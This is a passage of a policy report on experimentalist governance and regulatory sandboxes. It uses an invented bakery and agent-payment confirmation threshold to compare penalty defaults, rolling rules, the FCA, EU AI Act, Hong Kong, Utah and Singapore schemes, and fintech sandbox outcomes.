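Peer review on its own is weak. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge that without some sanction, participants may ignore its recommendations, take part only superficially, or manipulate their figures to look good. In *Global Experimentalist Governance*, De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014) add that reluctance to participate "easily drifts into obstructionism".

The remedy is a penalty default, an unattractive rule that applies if the parties fail to report or to agree on a better one. The idea comes from contract law, where courts use default rules to fill gaps in agreements. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner pointed out that a rule most parties would not have wanted can be the better default if it makes someone disclose information. For example, a seller who breaks a contract may owe damages only for foreseeable losses. Under this rule, a bakery that would lose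 its largest customer if its flour arrived late has a reason to tell the mill beforehand, and the two can then bargain over the risk.

Regulators can use the same device. Sabel and Simon cite the US Endangered Species Act, which bars a developer from building where endangered species live unless the developer agrees on a conservation plan with local stakeholders. For agent payments, the default might require any network that fails to report to get the user's confirmation for every payment, however small. Few people would use an agent that needed their approval for a three-cent payment, so the network would have good reason to report.

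Sabel and Zeitlin distinguish a penalty default from the ordinary threat that the state will step in and regulate, which officials could do tolerably well. A penalty default is so unworkable that all the parties want to avoid it. The European Commission used one in the Florence Electricity Forum, where governments and companies negotiated rules for trading power across borders. When talks stalled, the Commission threatened to apply competition law. That law works case by case and after the event, so it could not have produced the detailed rules the market needed. But the parties could not predict how it would affect them, and the threat kept them negotiating.

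However, a threat that would harm everyone may be hard to believe. A regulator is unlikely to cripple all of its country's agent payments over poor reports from the networks. It could more credibly apply the default to one network at a time, leaving customers free to switch to another.

The regulator also has to choose carefully what to punish. Sabel and Simon warn that harsh punishment for accidental harm leads firms to hide it, so experimentalist regimes tend to reserve harsh penalties for failing to plan or report. Even then, the reports may be wrong. The US Toxics Release Inventory requires some 30,000 facilities to report estimates of their releases of about 650 chemicals. According to Sabel and colleagues, a facility can face penalties for not filing but not for filing inaccurate figures, and the Environmental Protection Agency does little to check them. Companies that compare badly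 with others lose share value, which gives managers a reason to cut pollution but also to understate it. Sabel and his colleagues regard the inventory as strong evidence that public comparison improves performance, but reported emissions could fall either because facilities pollute less or because they underreport.

### The Montreal Protocol's sector committees

De Burca and colleagues find every part of the cycle in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer from chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigeration. It came into force in 1989 after more than a decade of dispute. Governments agreed that the chemicals were a threat but disagreed about how serious the threat was and whether industry could find substitutes.

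They therefore made the treaty easy to revise. It set an initial schedule for phasing out the chemicals, with exceptions for "essential" uses that had no substitute. Member countries had to report what they produced, imported and exported each year. Every four years they had to reassess the controls based on expert panels' findings.

Much of the learning took place in sector committees that the treaty's designers had foreseen only vaguely. Each Technical Options Committee covered one use of the chemicals, such as solvents, refrigerants or fire extinguishers. Its working groups brought together firms that made the chemicals and firms that used them. The groups visited plants to evaluate processes that didn't use the chemicals, looked for ways to reduce leaks, and ran pilot projects with new substances. According to De Burca and colleagues, if a sector struggled to find a substitute, the committee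 could authorize an exemption or allow more time after a formal request from the panel that oversaw the committees. To reduce the risk of capture, only users, regulators and standard setters could be formal members, so the chemicals' makers could join the working groups but not the committees.

The members revised the institutions too. Poorer countries could postpone the controls and draw on a fund financed by richer ones, but the early arrangements overstretched both the countries and the fund. During the 1990s the members replaced them with a more demanding system. To get money, a country had to set up a national ozone unit and write a phase-out plan for each sector. The secretariat stayed small, with six to eight programme officers, and mainly passed information between the centre and the national units.

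The treaty also had a penalty default. It restricted trade in the chemicals with non-member countries, and in the early years members that failed to cooperate faced threats of trade sanctions. The European Union could penalize its own member states for failing to report data.

Many people regard the protocol as one of the most successful environmental agreements. But De Burca and colleagues do not try to evaluate experimentalist governance, and we cannot tell from one success how much was due to the committees rather than to the trade threats, the money or the arrival of workable substitutes. The protocol also had an advantage that most technical parameters lack, because everyone knew the aim was to use less of the chemicals and eventually almost none. Payment confirmations have no such clear direction, since asking the user every time and never asking are both bad rules.

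### An invented example: when should an agent ask?

Suppose three places require users to confirm agent payments above £50, £100 and £200 respectively. After a year they report the results below. All figures are invented and are per 10,000 payments. The last two columns add fraud losses to the cost of users' time, first at 5p per confirmation and then at 20p.

| Threshold | Fraud losses | Confirmations | Total cost at 5p | Total cost at 20p |
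|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £40 | 3,000 | £190 | £640 |
| £100 | £55 | 1,200 | £115 | £295 |
| £200 | £160 | 400 | £180 | £240 |

The £100 threshold is the cheapest if a confirmation costs the user 5p, but the £200 threshold is the cheapest if it costs 20p. The two are equal at about 13p, where the £105 of extra fraud under the higher threshold matches the cost of the 800 confirmations it avoids. The £50 threshold is the cheapest only if a confirmation costs less than about 0.8p.

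Researchers could narrow the range of estimates by timing how long people take to confirm. If a user's time is worth £18 an hour, 5p covers ten seconds and 20p covers forty. But the regulator can't determine by measurement whether the baker's lost seconds should count at all, or whether an hour of a pensioner's time is worth as much as a lawyer's. A payment firm that refunds fraud but doesn't pay for its users' time will consider only fraud losses and prefer £50. A merchant who loses a sale whenever a user ignores the request will prefer £200. The regulator might also count each pound of fraud twice, because fraud falls heavily on a few people. At 20p per confirmation, the totals for £50, £100 and £200 would then be £680, £350 and £400, making £100 the cheapest again.

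The comparison is still useful. A fourth place that reported £60 in fraud and 1,500 confirmations would be doing worse than the £100 place on both measures and would have to explain why. The reports might also reveal a better rule. If a fifth place asked for confirmation only when the agent paid a seller for the first time, and reported £50 in fraud and 350 confirmations, it would beat the £100 and £200 places on both measures.

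Experimentalists put much of their hope in discoveries like this. Sabel, Fung and Karkkainen argue that environmentalists and industrialists can cooperate because comparing alternatives turns up unexpected solutions that both can accept for now. But a discovery can reduce a conflict without ending it. Here, the £50 place still has the least fraud, and someone has to decide whether 2,650 fewer interruptions are worth another £10 of fraud.

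### How a rolling rule differs from its neighbours

Several more familiar instruments could also set the threshold at £100 for now. Under a sunset clause, the rule would expire on a set date unless lawmakers renewed it, but nobody would necessarily have to collect evidence first. Payment firms that wanted no threshold could stay silent and wait for the rule to expire. A penalty default discourages silence by giving firms that stay silent a rule they like less.

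A one-off pilot would test £100 once and end with a report, after which the permanent rule might stay unchanged for decades. Guidance could recommend £100 and change at short notice, but firms would be free to ignore it. A versioned technical standard such as MCP has regular releases but is voluntary and requires no reports. A review clause comes closest to a rolling rule because it requires an evaluation by a set date, but the evaluation may not lead to a revision, and often there is only one rule to evaluate.

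### Does agent infrastructure meet the theory's conditions?

In 2011 Sabel and Zeitlin wrote that international regimes of this kind do not need a narrow set of favourable conditions to succeed. In 2014 De Burca and colleagues, including Sabel, were more cautious and suggested several conditions under which such regimes are likely to thrive.

The theory assumes that nobody knows the right answer in advance. That is true of many agent parameters, since fraud and the agents themselves keep changing, but less true of basic security. Engineers already know that a seller should check a digital signature, and letting some places skip the check would teach them little.

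The theory also suits situations where no single actor can impose a solution. Agent payments fit well at the international level, because no regulator can dictate to the others and rival companies back competing protocols. Power is more concentrated within a protocol, where a small group of maintainers can change the specification for everyone who uses it. If one company came to dominate agent payments, it would have little reason to explain itself to peers. Where one specification applies worldwide, as with MCP's notice periods, there is also no local variation to compare.

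Participants also need comparable measures. Places can count fraud losses and confirmations if they agree on definitions, such as whether one tap that approves five payments is one confirmation or five. Mistaken purchases remain harder to count.

Willingness to disclose may be the condition least likely to hold. Fraud figures can embarrass a network and help its competitors, and thieves could use a public table of them to find the weakest checks. A regulator could collect the details in confidence and publish only totals, but outsiders would then find it harder to spot a misleading report.

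De Burca and colleagues add that governments must not be deadlocked over basic principles. They expect the method to work poorly where there are serious conflicts over who gains and who loses, where no penalty default is available, and where mistakes are harmful and irreversible. The threshold example involves only a mild conflict over gains and losses, and a regulator can reverse a bad threshold quickly. The method suits emergency stops less well, because a badly set trigger could do lasting damage before the first review.

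### Who answers for the result?

Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, considers the theory a useful way to describe policymaking in complex and diverse political systems, but argues that properly judging its contribution to democracy requires more attention to representation. If a panel of officials and payment experts raises the threshold from £100 to £200 and fraud nearly triples, the victims cannot vote the panel out.

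Sabel and Zeitlin reply that ordinary accountability fails here too, because it requires a legislature that knows what it wants and can check whether officials delivered it. When nobody knows enough to write precise instructions, holding officials to their instructions achieves little. They propose "dynamic accountability", in which officials must justify their choices to peers who understand the work. They draw on a study by Nicolaides and co-authors, who would also let people challenge the decisions in court.

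This makes it more likely that someone will catch a bad decision, but it gives fraud victims no say in which decisions count as bad. A legislature could partly fix that by deciding how much weight to give users' time and victims' losses, while leaving the threshold itself to the cycle. Setting the weights this way fits poorly with a theory in which people discover their goals while pursuing them, but the legislature could revise the weights too.

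### Can powerful actors steer the experiment?

*Experimentation* (2018), a chapter in the book *Governing Climate Change*, argues that experiments can help powerful actors impose their own preferences while appearing to settle a technical question. Much of the politics happens before the trial starts, when someone decides what to test and what to measure.

The chapter's main example is the Clean Development Mechanism, which let countries meet climate commitments partly by paying for emission cuts in poorer countries. The idea was highly controversial when it appeared in the late 1980s. Some people cared most about justice between rich and poor countries or about sharing technology, and others about cutting costs. While the argument continued, advocates including Norway, the Netherlands and the World Bank started trials, beginning with electricity companies that paid for tree planting in Guatemala.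 The experts who ran the trials focused on measuring the emissions saved per dollar. They concluded that the scheme would not reach its potential unless investors received credits for the cuts. In 2001 governments adopted a mechanism based on the trials. The decision was theirs, but by then one version of the idea had a decade of projects behind it, far more than the others.

The same could happen with the threshold. If payment firms design the trial and measure only fraud, the place with the £50 threshold will come out ahead, and the report will still look neutral.

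Sabel argues in an interview with Ditta that keeping regulators away from firms doesn't solve the problem. Regulators have to get their information from someone, and if they are hard to reach, whoever does reach them gains enormous influence. He thinks it is better to include many interests, publish results continuously and let people negotiate in the open. Sabel concedes that people can manipulate any system, and De Burca and colleagues mention that people might manipulate this one by softening their criticism in return for access to decision makers.

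Openness helps only if outsiders can change the measures as well as read the results. The theory allows for this, because participants revise the measures in each cycle. But a consumer group that joins at the first review will find a year of data on fraud and none on users' time. It would need to be included before the trial begins, and would probably need money to hire someone who understands payment systems. *Experimentation* calls for overarching rules on how such experiments are run, with public scrutiny and a "solid democratic constitution".

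### What does it cost to keep changing the rules?

According to Innovation Growth Lab's *Anticipatory regulation*, the dominant view for decades was that regulation should be constant, simple and predictable so that markets could find the best uses for new technology. Rolling rules are less constant. A seller that designs its checkout around a £100 threshold may have to rebuild it a year later, and a small seller will feel the cost more than a large one. Firms may also put off investing until the next review.

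Fixed rules also have drawbacks. *Adaptive regulation* argues that if the EU had adopted its AI Act before November 2022, the law's structure would have become rigid before foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's agents, became commercially important. Broad wording can cover new variations on a familiar technology, but not a change that undermines the law's basic assumptions.

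A regulator can also make the timing of revisions predictable even when their content is not. Dorf and Sabel's rules include grace periods, which work much like MCP's notice periods. The regulator could go further and announce that the threshold will stay between £50 and £200 for three years. Sellers could then build a checkout that works anywhere in that range, so a revision would require little more than changing a setting. Moving from a threshold to the first-payment rule would take much more work, because every seller and payment firm would have to agree on what counts as a new seller.

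## How does a regulatory sandbox work, and which ones are testing AI agents?

A regulatory sandbox begins with one firm and one product and leaves the rules for everyone else unchanged, whereas a rolling rule binds every firm it covers from the start. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms and markets, publishes its sandbox procedure in enough detail for readers to follow an applicant through it.

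### One firm's year in the sandbox

Suppose a start-up has built an agent that pays small firms' suppliers, and the bakery wants to try it. The agent checks each invoice against what arrived and pays bills under £50 without asking.

The start-up applies online, describing the product and how it plans to test it. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, officials aim to decide within two or three weeks whether the application can go on to a full assessment. A panel of senior staff then takes another 8 to 12 weeks. A firm that fails at the first stage gets no detailed feedback and cannot appeal.

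Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria*, the product must be genuinely innovative and clearly benefit consumers, and the firm must need the sandbox. Already having a dedicated supervisor who could answer its question counts against a firm, as does being able to get the answer without a live test.

These entry tests favour new consumer products over infrastructure. The FCA discourages applications for conventional payment models and for escrow, compliance or operational tools, unless the firm can show how its version differs. A registry that cancels stolen credentials looks like an operational tool, so it seems less likely to be admitted than an agent that pays a bakery's bills, even though far more people may come to depend on the registry.

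If the panel accepts the start-up, a case officer spends about four weeks helping it prepare. The FCA expects a small test with few customers but sets no standard limits, so the testing plan has to specify them. The start-up's plan might cap the test at 200 customers, £50 per payment and £500 per customer per week, and promise a refund whenever the agent pays by mistake. Firms in the sandbox still need a licence, so the start-up must also apply for "restricted authorisation", which lets it carry out only the agreed test.

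Testing normally lasts about six months. Within three months of finishing, the start-up must send the FCA a report on the results and the main lessons. If the test went well, the start-up can apply to have the restrictions lifted and trade as a fully authorised firm.

Together, the stages up to the end of the test take 40 to 45 weeks, not counting the wait for authorisation, and the report may arrive three months later. MCP is now due for two releases a year, so the start-up's report could describe how its agent behaved under a version that others have stopped using.

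The report also reaches very few people. The FCA keeps each proposal confidential and shares information outside the agency only if the firm consents or the law requires it. Under the procedure, neither side has to publish the results, so a second start-up with the same idea could repeat the first one's mistakes. In a rolling-rule regime, by contrast, reports exist mainly so that others can compare them.

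### What the regulator can relax

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* describes several forms of help for firms. The weakest is an informal steer, an early opinion that the firm follows at its own risk and that the FCA may later change. Individual guidance explains how the FCA would interpret its rules for the firm's test. The FCA may also be able to waive or modify one of its own rules that makes the test too difficult. If neither guidance nor a waiver is possible, it can promise by letter not to take enforcement action during the test.

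The start-up's hardest legal question is whether a customer has consented to a payment the agent makes. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 require the customer's explicit consent, a requirement that Payment Expert (2026) describes as designed for humans making deliberate decisions. Existing provisions on standing authority to pay only partly settle whether the baker, by telling the agent in January to pay any bill under £50, consented to a particular payment in June. The FCA cannot waive the regulations, because they are national law. A no-enforcement letter would protect the start-up from the FCA's own disciplinary action, but a customer could still claim the money back.

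Even when the FCA can grant a waiver, the waiver covers only one firm. If a waiver let the start-up issue longer-lived credentials, the flour mill could still refuse them, and the test would measure the mill's caution more than the effect of the longer lifetime. To test a setting that several firms share, a regulator would need to admit the start-up, the mill and the payment firm to the sandbox together and give them matching relief.

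### Regulatory, operational and hybrid sandboxes

Many schemes called sandboxes do not relax any rules. An operational sandbox is a technical test environment that provides data, models or computing power. One example is the FCA's Digital Sandbox, which gives firms data sets for building prototypes. A hybrid sandbox adds a regulator's guidance to the technical environment, and some also offer relief from rules.

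A scheme can alter a legal requirement only if the legislation behind it allows this, and a regulator can usually set aside only rules that it made itself. Calling a computing platform a regulatory sandbox does not give its operator the power to set aside rules.

For some technical parameters, though, an operational sandbox is the better place to start. Engineers can simulate thousands of bakeries, steal their credentials, and compare the losses when revocation takes ten minutes and when it takes one. No real bakery loses money, and every simulated firm can apply the same setting at once. But simulated bakers don't tire of approval requests, so the engineers would learn little about the right threshold for requesting approval.

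### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, either its own or shared with other states. Firms don't have to take part. In 2026, the EU's legislators agreed amendments that moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Spain started early, choosing 12 AI systems for a pilot in 2025, then used what it learned to write guides for other firms.

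A participant and the national authority agree on a plan that sets out the project's aims, methods, conditions and duration. If the participant keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the AI Act. The participant remains liable for any damage it causes to others. The authority can suspend the test if serious risks emerge that nobody can adequately reduce.

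Most of the start-up's legal risk comes from payment, consumer and data protection law, which this protection may not cover. An agent that pays for flour is probably not "high-risk" under the Act, so few of the Act's heavier duties would apply to it. The immunity extends to the other laws only if the authorities responsible for them actively helped supervise the project and gave guidance on compliance. If a technology ministry runs the sandbox alone, the payments supervisor could still fine the start-up.

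Under Article 57, authorities must use the discretion they already have in law to support innovation, but they cannot waive the Act's requirements. Article 58 calls for common EU rules on applying to, taking part in and leaving a sandbox. It also gives applicants the right to a decision within three months and lets small firms take part for free in most cases.

Article 59 comes closest to changing a rule. Data protection law generally restricts how firms reuse personal data for a new purpose, but Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse it to develop AI that serves a substantial public interest in certain fields. These fields include health, energy and transport, but not paying invoices. Participants must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the personal data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards.

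Article 60 covers real-world tests outside a sandbox for certain high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit. A firm submits a plan to the market surveillance authority, and in most countries it may begin testing if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days. The test can last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. The people involved must normally give informed consent, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

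The Act is stricter about reporting than the FCA's procedure. When a project ends, the authority must write an exit report on the results and lessons, which the firm can use as evidence that it complies with the Act. The public sees this report only if the firm and the authority both agree. Each authority must also report every year to the EU's AI Office and to the board of national representatives on incidents, lessons and, where relevant, possible revisions of the Act. It must put these annual reports or summaries of them online. This gives the EU a formal way to use trial results to change the rules, though nobody is obliged to act on a recommendation.

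### Hong Kong's agent trials

In Hong Kong, four financial regulators and Cyberport, a technology centre, run a hybrid scheme called the GenA.I. Sandbox++. Participants receive regulatory guidance and technical support, according to GMT8 Press' *The Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission, together with three regulatory agencies* (2026).

On 27 August 2026 the regulators announced a first group devoted to agents. They had chosen 36 uses from nearly 100 proposals, involving 30 financial institutions and 27 technology partners, the Hong Kong Government reported. They ranked proposals by innovation, technical complexity and potential value to the financial industry, with advice from a committee of academics. The criteria did not include whether a trial would answer a question about a rule.

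The trials cover whole processes, such as opening an account or settling an insurance claim, and run on Cyberport's supercomputing platform. An annex from the MPFA (2026), the pensions regulator among the four, lists "agentic payment" and a group of agents that look for fraud as examples. Google and Visa, two of the technology partners, also help write the protocols that agents use to pay, but in these trials they are helping banks build particular services.

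Some of the trials come closer to infrastructure because they test AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The Standard's *Hong Kong unveils first cohort of GenAI Sandbox* traces this to an "AI vs AI" theme in the previous round, and the MPFA's examples include a "judge" that checks a chatbot in real time. Such an overseer needs a threshold for how suspicious an action must look before the overseer stops it. Customers wait while staff check harmless payments if the threshold is too low, and fraud gets through if it is too high. A bank could find a good threshold for its own agents during the trial, and other banks would benefit if it published the figures.

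The regulators and the banks will decide whether that happens. After the earlier round, the HKMA (2025), Hong Kong's monetary authority and banking regulator, held a symposium to share the results. It also worked with Amazon Web Services on a chatbot that answers questions about the sandbox's practical guidance. These are useful ways to spread good practice, but banks at a symposium have an incentive to present the agents that worked and leave out any that made mistakes, such as paying the wrong supplier.

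In November 2026 the HKMA launched a separate initiative, Project SAGE, on the governance and security risks of agents that carry out financial transactions. Banks and payment providers were exploring such agents at the time, according to *Know your agent* (Cheng, 2026). The project's subject is closer to shared infrastructure than a trial at one bank would be, because one bank's safeguard does little for a customer whose agent also deals with five others.

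### Two British schemes: synthetic data and real customers

The FCA runs two schemes for AI in addition to its general sandbox. One, the Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms powerful computing, AI tools, expert mentors and synthetic data that imitates real financial records. The FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* reports that the FCA chose 21 organisations from 199 applications for the second round. They have access from 13 July to 31 December 2026, and one aim is to make payments by agents safer. NVIDIA and the data company NayaOne support the scheme, and the FCA announced separately that Anthropic provides its Claude models.

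Taking part does not mean the FCA has approved a product. Applicants have to show that their idea is new, feasible and likely to benefit someone, and that they need this environment to develop it. Participants could present their work at a showcase in November. The scheme is meant to inform future regulation, but its entry criteria, like Hong Kong's, concern the quality of the product.

AI Live Testing takes over when a firm is ready to try its system on real customers. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* divides it into three phases:

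1. In the discovery phase, the firm and the FCA discuss what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and what could go wrong.
2. They then examine whether the firm's planned tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks.
3. The firm runs the system in the market and monitors it against the agreed measures, and the two sides evaluate the findings together.

Advai, an AI testing company, gives technical help throughout. The FCA may offer guidance and waive or modify requirements. It expects participants to already have any licence their service needs, so the scheme suits a bank better than an unlicensed start-up.

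The FCA (2026) chose eight firms for the second group, including Barclays, UBS and the payments company GoCardless. In April 2026 they began testing uses that include payments by agents. AI Live Testing is therefore one of the few official schemes where agents' mistakes can cost real customers money, and so one of the few that can show how customers respond to those mistakes.

The FCA has promised to publish an evaluation of whether the scheme met its objectives, and may then make the scheme permanent. In January 2026 it expected to publish towards the end of the year, but when it announced the second group it gave the first quarter of 2027 instead. The evaluation will review the scheme rather than the rules that participants worked under. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, is a collection of good and poor practice that draws on both schemes, and other firms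 can learn from it without waiting for the evaluation.

Neither scheme aims to create new AI rules. The FCA summed up its AI policy as "no new rules" in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*, a speech announcing the second group for AI Live Testing. It prefers to apply existing, broadly worded duties. HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* supports that approach and finds that plenty of regulatory support exists, but that firms' main difficulty is now accessing it and applying it consistently.

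Broad duties go out of date more slowly than numbers, but a firm can learn from a test how to satisfy a broad duty without the test producing a number that other firms can rely on.

The FCA and the Treasury are also modernising the rules on payment services and will consider whether agents require changes, according to The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*. The agentic payment trials could supply evidence for that work, but only if someone asks the participants the right questions while the trials are running.

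### Who will define an agent's identity and authority?

The shared parts of British agent payments are still only recommendations. Sheldon Mills led a review for the FCA on how advanced AI will affect consumers and financial firms. The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* lists the review's seven recommendations to the FCA's board, including laying the foundations for agentic finance and expanding the AI Lab, the unit that runs the two AI schemes.

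The foundations would include agent IDs and a way for consumers to give an agent limited authority that they can withdraw and others can verify. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the UK does not yet define agent identity and that *The Mills Review* does not propose an approach to digital identity. The review does warn that separate commercial standards may not work together. In the foreword, Mills writes that risks will shift from harm within one firm to harm across the whole system, but that this is no reason to rush into writing rules.

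That shift is awkward for sandboxes that admit one product at a time. If Barclays tests an agent and finds it safe, the FCA learns about that agent, but not what happens when agents from ten banks deal with the same dishonest seller.

The Treasury's plan gives high priority to a "trust framework" for payments by agents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The framework would settle who is accountable when agents transact and would standardise how firms identify and verify them. The plan treats payments as a practical first case for more complex autonomous systems.

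In November 2026, the FCA published guidance for firms, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms should work out how to recognize a customer's agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do, and should consider whether to accept its payments at all. For now, each firm has to answer these questions itself, so two banks could follow the guidance carefully and still reach incompatible answers.

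The FCA also plans to hold an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, technology providers and policymakers. Participants could agree on what an agent ID must contain or how quickly an issuer must revoke one, but they would need a trial to find out whether the chosen time limit works.

### Utah, Singapore and Delaware

Utah's sandbox has more direct influence over the legal consequences companies face. A 2024 law set up an AI learning laboratory in the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. A company can negotiate an agreement that reduces its fines, gives it time to correct a violation before any penalty applies, or sets other terms suited to its product. An agreement lasts up to twelve months, and the office can extend it once. A proposed federal law, the SANDBOX Act, would similarly offer companies waivers of federal rules.

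In January 2026 Utah announced a test with Doctronic, a health company whose AI system renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. The system counts as an agent because it acts for patients, though it does not depend on dealing with other agents. Under the agreement, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system worked alone. That number is effectively a technical parameter. The state could have chosen 50 or 1,000, and the errors doctors find in their reviews are the natural evidence for revising it.

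Each year, the office must report the laboratory's findings to a legislative committee and recommend legislation. The laboratory's early work concerned mental health chatbots, and the legislature drew on that work in a law on these chatbots that it passed in 2025.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox covers AI agents but does not relax the law for them. The government's media and technology authority and the AI Verify Foundation run the sandbox, which pairs companies that use AI with specialists who test it. The authority also published a voluntary governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026.

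Delaware is planning a sandbox specifically for AI agents. In July 2025 its governor signed a resolution directing the state's AI commission to develop one. Delaware would be a fitting place to test Hadfield's idea of registering agents like companies, since so many American companies register there. But testing can't begin until firms can enter the sandbox.

The table compares the schemes that have already admitted firms.

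| Scheme | What does it test? | Can it change a legal requirement? | Must anyone publish the lessons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA Regulatory Sandbox | One firm's product, with a few real customers | Yes, for that firm, if the FCA made the rule | No; the firm reports to the FCA |
| Supercharged Sandbox | Prototypes, on synthetic data | No; it offers technical support | No; firms can present at a showcase |
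| AI Live Testing | One firm's AI system, with real customers | Yes, on the same limits as the Regulatory Sandbox | The FCA has promised an evaluation |
| Hong Kong GenA.I. Sandbox++ | Financial firms' services | It offers guidance and technical support | The regulators shared earlier results by choice |
| EU AI Act sandboxes | AI systems before their release | Mostly no, but they give protection from fines and allow some reuse of data | Yes, in annual reports; exit reports only by agreement |
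| Utah's learning laboratory | One company's product | Yes, through an agreement on penalties and other terms | The office must report to the legislature |
| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox | Companies' AI applications | No; it offers technical testing | No; publication is by choice |

All seven test a product or system, but with little extra work some could also produce evidence about a setting that several products share. The FCA can already ask participants in AI Live Testing for their monitoring data. If two participants let agents pay without confirmation up to different limits, and counted fraud, mistaken payments and confirmations in the same way, the FCA could begin to compare the limits. The comparison would be better if each firm tried both limits on randomly chosen customers.

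## Did fintech sandboxes lead to changed rules?

Sandboxes that admit AI agents are too new to show whether regulators act on what they learn. Sandboxes for financial technology, or fintech, have a longer record. The FCA opened its sandbox in 2016, and ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes* reports a worldwide total of 199 regulatory sandboxes in 92 countries.

### Five ways a test can end

Take the start-up whose agent pays the bakery's bills under £50 without asking. Its test could lead to any of five results:

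- a licence for one firm, which lets the start-up trade under the same rules as everyone else;
- informal guidance, in which the regulator explains how it reads an existing rule, such as the one on consent to payments;
- a lasting waiver, which keeps the start-up exempt from a rule after the test ends;
- an amended regulatory rule, in which the regulator changes its own rule for all firms, for example by raising a £50 limit to £100;
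- an amended statute, in which the legislature changes the law, for example by redefining consent.

This section counts a new rule for an activity that had none as an amendment. Only an amended rule or statute changes what the law requires of a bank that never entered the sandbox. A licence doesn't change any rule, so the number of firms that "graduate" from a sandbox is weak evidence of whether the regulator revised its rules.

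Some sandboxes are meant only to help firms get a licence. *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), a joint report by the fintech group of the UN Special Advocate for inclusive finance (UNSGSA) and a Cambridge research centre (CCAF), distinguishes product tests from policy tests. In a product test, a firm finds out whether its service works and whether customers want it. In a policy test, the regulator finds out whether a particular rule should change, and then revises, cancels or endorses it. Endorsing a rule is also a result, but to outsiders it looks the same as ignoring the test, since the rule stays unchanged either way.

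### What the surveys counted

The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) reviewed 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries. About 50% of regulators reported that live testing had led to changed regulations, and 36% reported that they had fully authorized a firm.

The survey behind those percentages was small. The World Bank and CGAP, a research group that works on finance for poor people, approached 62 regulators for their *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019), and 31 responded. When asked whether their "innovation facilitators" had led to any regulatory changes, eleven said yes and thirteen said no. But innovation facilitators include advice desks and start-up programmes as well as sandboxes, so some of the eleven may have changed a rule after a meeting rather than a sandbox test.

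The World Bank's 50% and 36% come from a separate chart that covers only sandbox tests and omits the number of regulators who answered. At least fourteen must have answered to produce these percentages and the 7% who reported that a firm had changed its business model. If only fourteen answered, the 50% represents seven regulators.

The regulators were also assessing their own work, and the organizers kept each country's answers confidential, so outsiders cannot check which rules changed or how. CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* examined public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes and found little evidence of formal rule changes, despite what regulators had reported in the survey. It acknowledged that the effects might be informal or slow to appear, which was a fair reservation in 2019, when the oldest of these sandboxes had been running for about three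 years.

UNSGSA and CCAF relied on interviews with more than 40 regulators and other experts. They report that around a dozen regulators had used, or planned to use, sandboxes to find and remove rules that unintentionally obstruct useful services. This figure includes plans, so it is not a count of changed rules.

Later figures mostly measure how the firms fared. The FCA (2026) estimates that about 71% of the firms that have used its sandbox are still active. One major study found that participants raised more capital than comparable firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* These figures don't show whether sandboxes led to changed rules, because a firm can survive and attract investors without any rule changing.

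When a rule changed after a sandbox test, the test may not have caused the change. Some policymakers told the World Bank that the change came from open discussion with firms, which a regulator can have without a sandbox. Germany's financial supervisors decided against a sandbox and hold regular consultation meetings instead. Those contacts led them to adjust how they apply some rules, such as those on the qualifications a fintech's directors need.

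Singapore's experience was similar. Its central bank gave guidance to 140 organizations in connection with its sandbox. UNSGSA and CCAF report that forty of them applied, and that about thirty of those either withdrew or turned out not to need a sandbox. A table by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2022) lists only four firms for Singapore's main sandbox. Most of the firms apparently needed only informal guidance, which they got, though the sandbox looks like a failure if the aim was to test products.

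### Selfies, QR codes and crowdfunding

Malaysia is one of the clearest examples of a sandbox test leading to a changed rule. Its law required firms to check a new customer's identity in person, which made it hard to open accounts online, particularly in rural areas. WorldRemit, a British money-transfer company, tested remote checks in the central bank's sandbox. Customers liked them and the central bank was satisfied, so it amended its rules to let money-transfer firms verify people remotely, including by selfie. At the time of UNSGSA and CCAF's report, the sandbox had received 59 applications and produced one graduate, but the rule change helped other firms more than a long list of graduates might have.

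The sandbox probably caused this change, because the rule blocked the product and the body that ran the test could amend the rule. However, the published accounts do not give the number of false identities that got through or the number the central bank would have accepted, so another regulator could copy the decision but would learn little about how strict a remote check needs to be.

Thailand's central bank used its sandbox to test QR payments, which are closer to agent infrastructure. Banks need a common standard so that their customers can all pay with the same shop's QR code. Eight financial institutions took part, and the World Bank credits the exercise with helping the central bank develop common standards and business rules. But UNSGSA and CCAF describe the eight as testing services that already used the QR standard. If so, the sandbox did not create the standard, though it may have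 refined it or helped it spread.

It can be hard to tell when a rule changed. The World Bank writes in one place that sandbox tests in Kenya "led to updated guidelines" on crowdfunded loans, and in another that the regulator uses the tests to create such guidelines. The guidelines may be finished or still in development.

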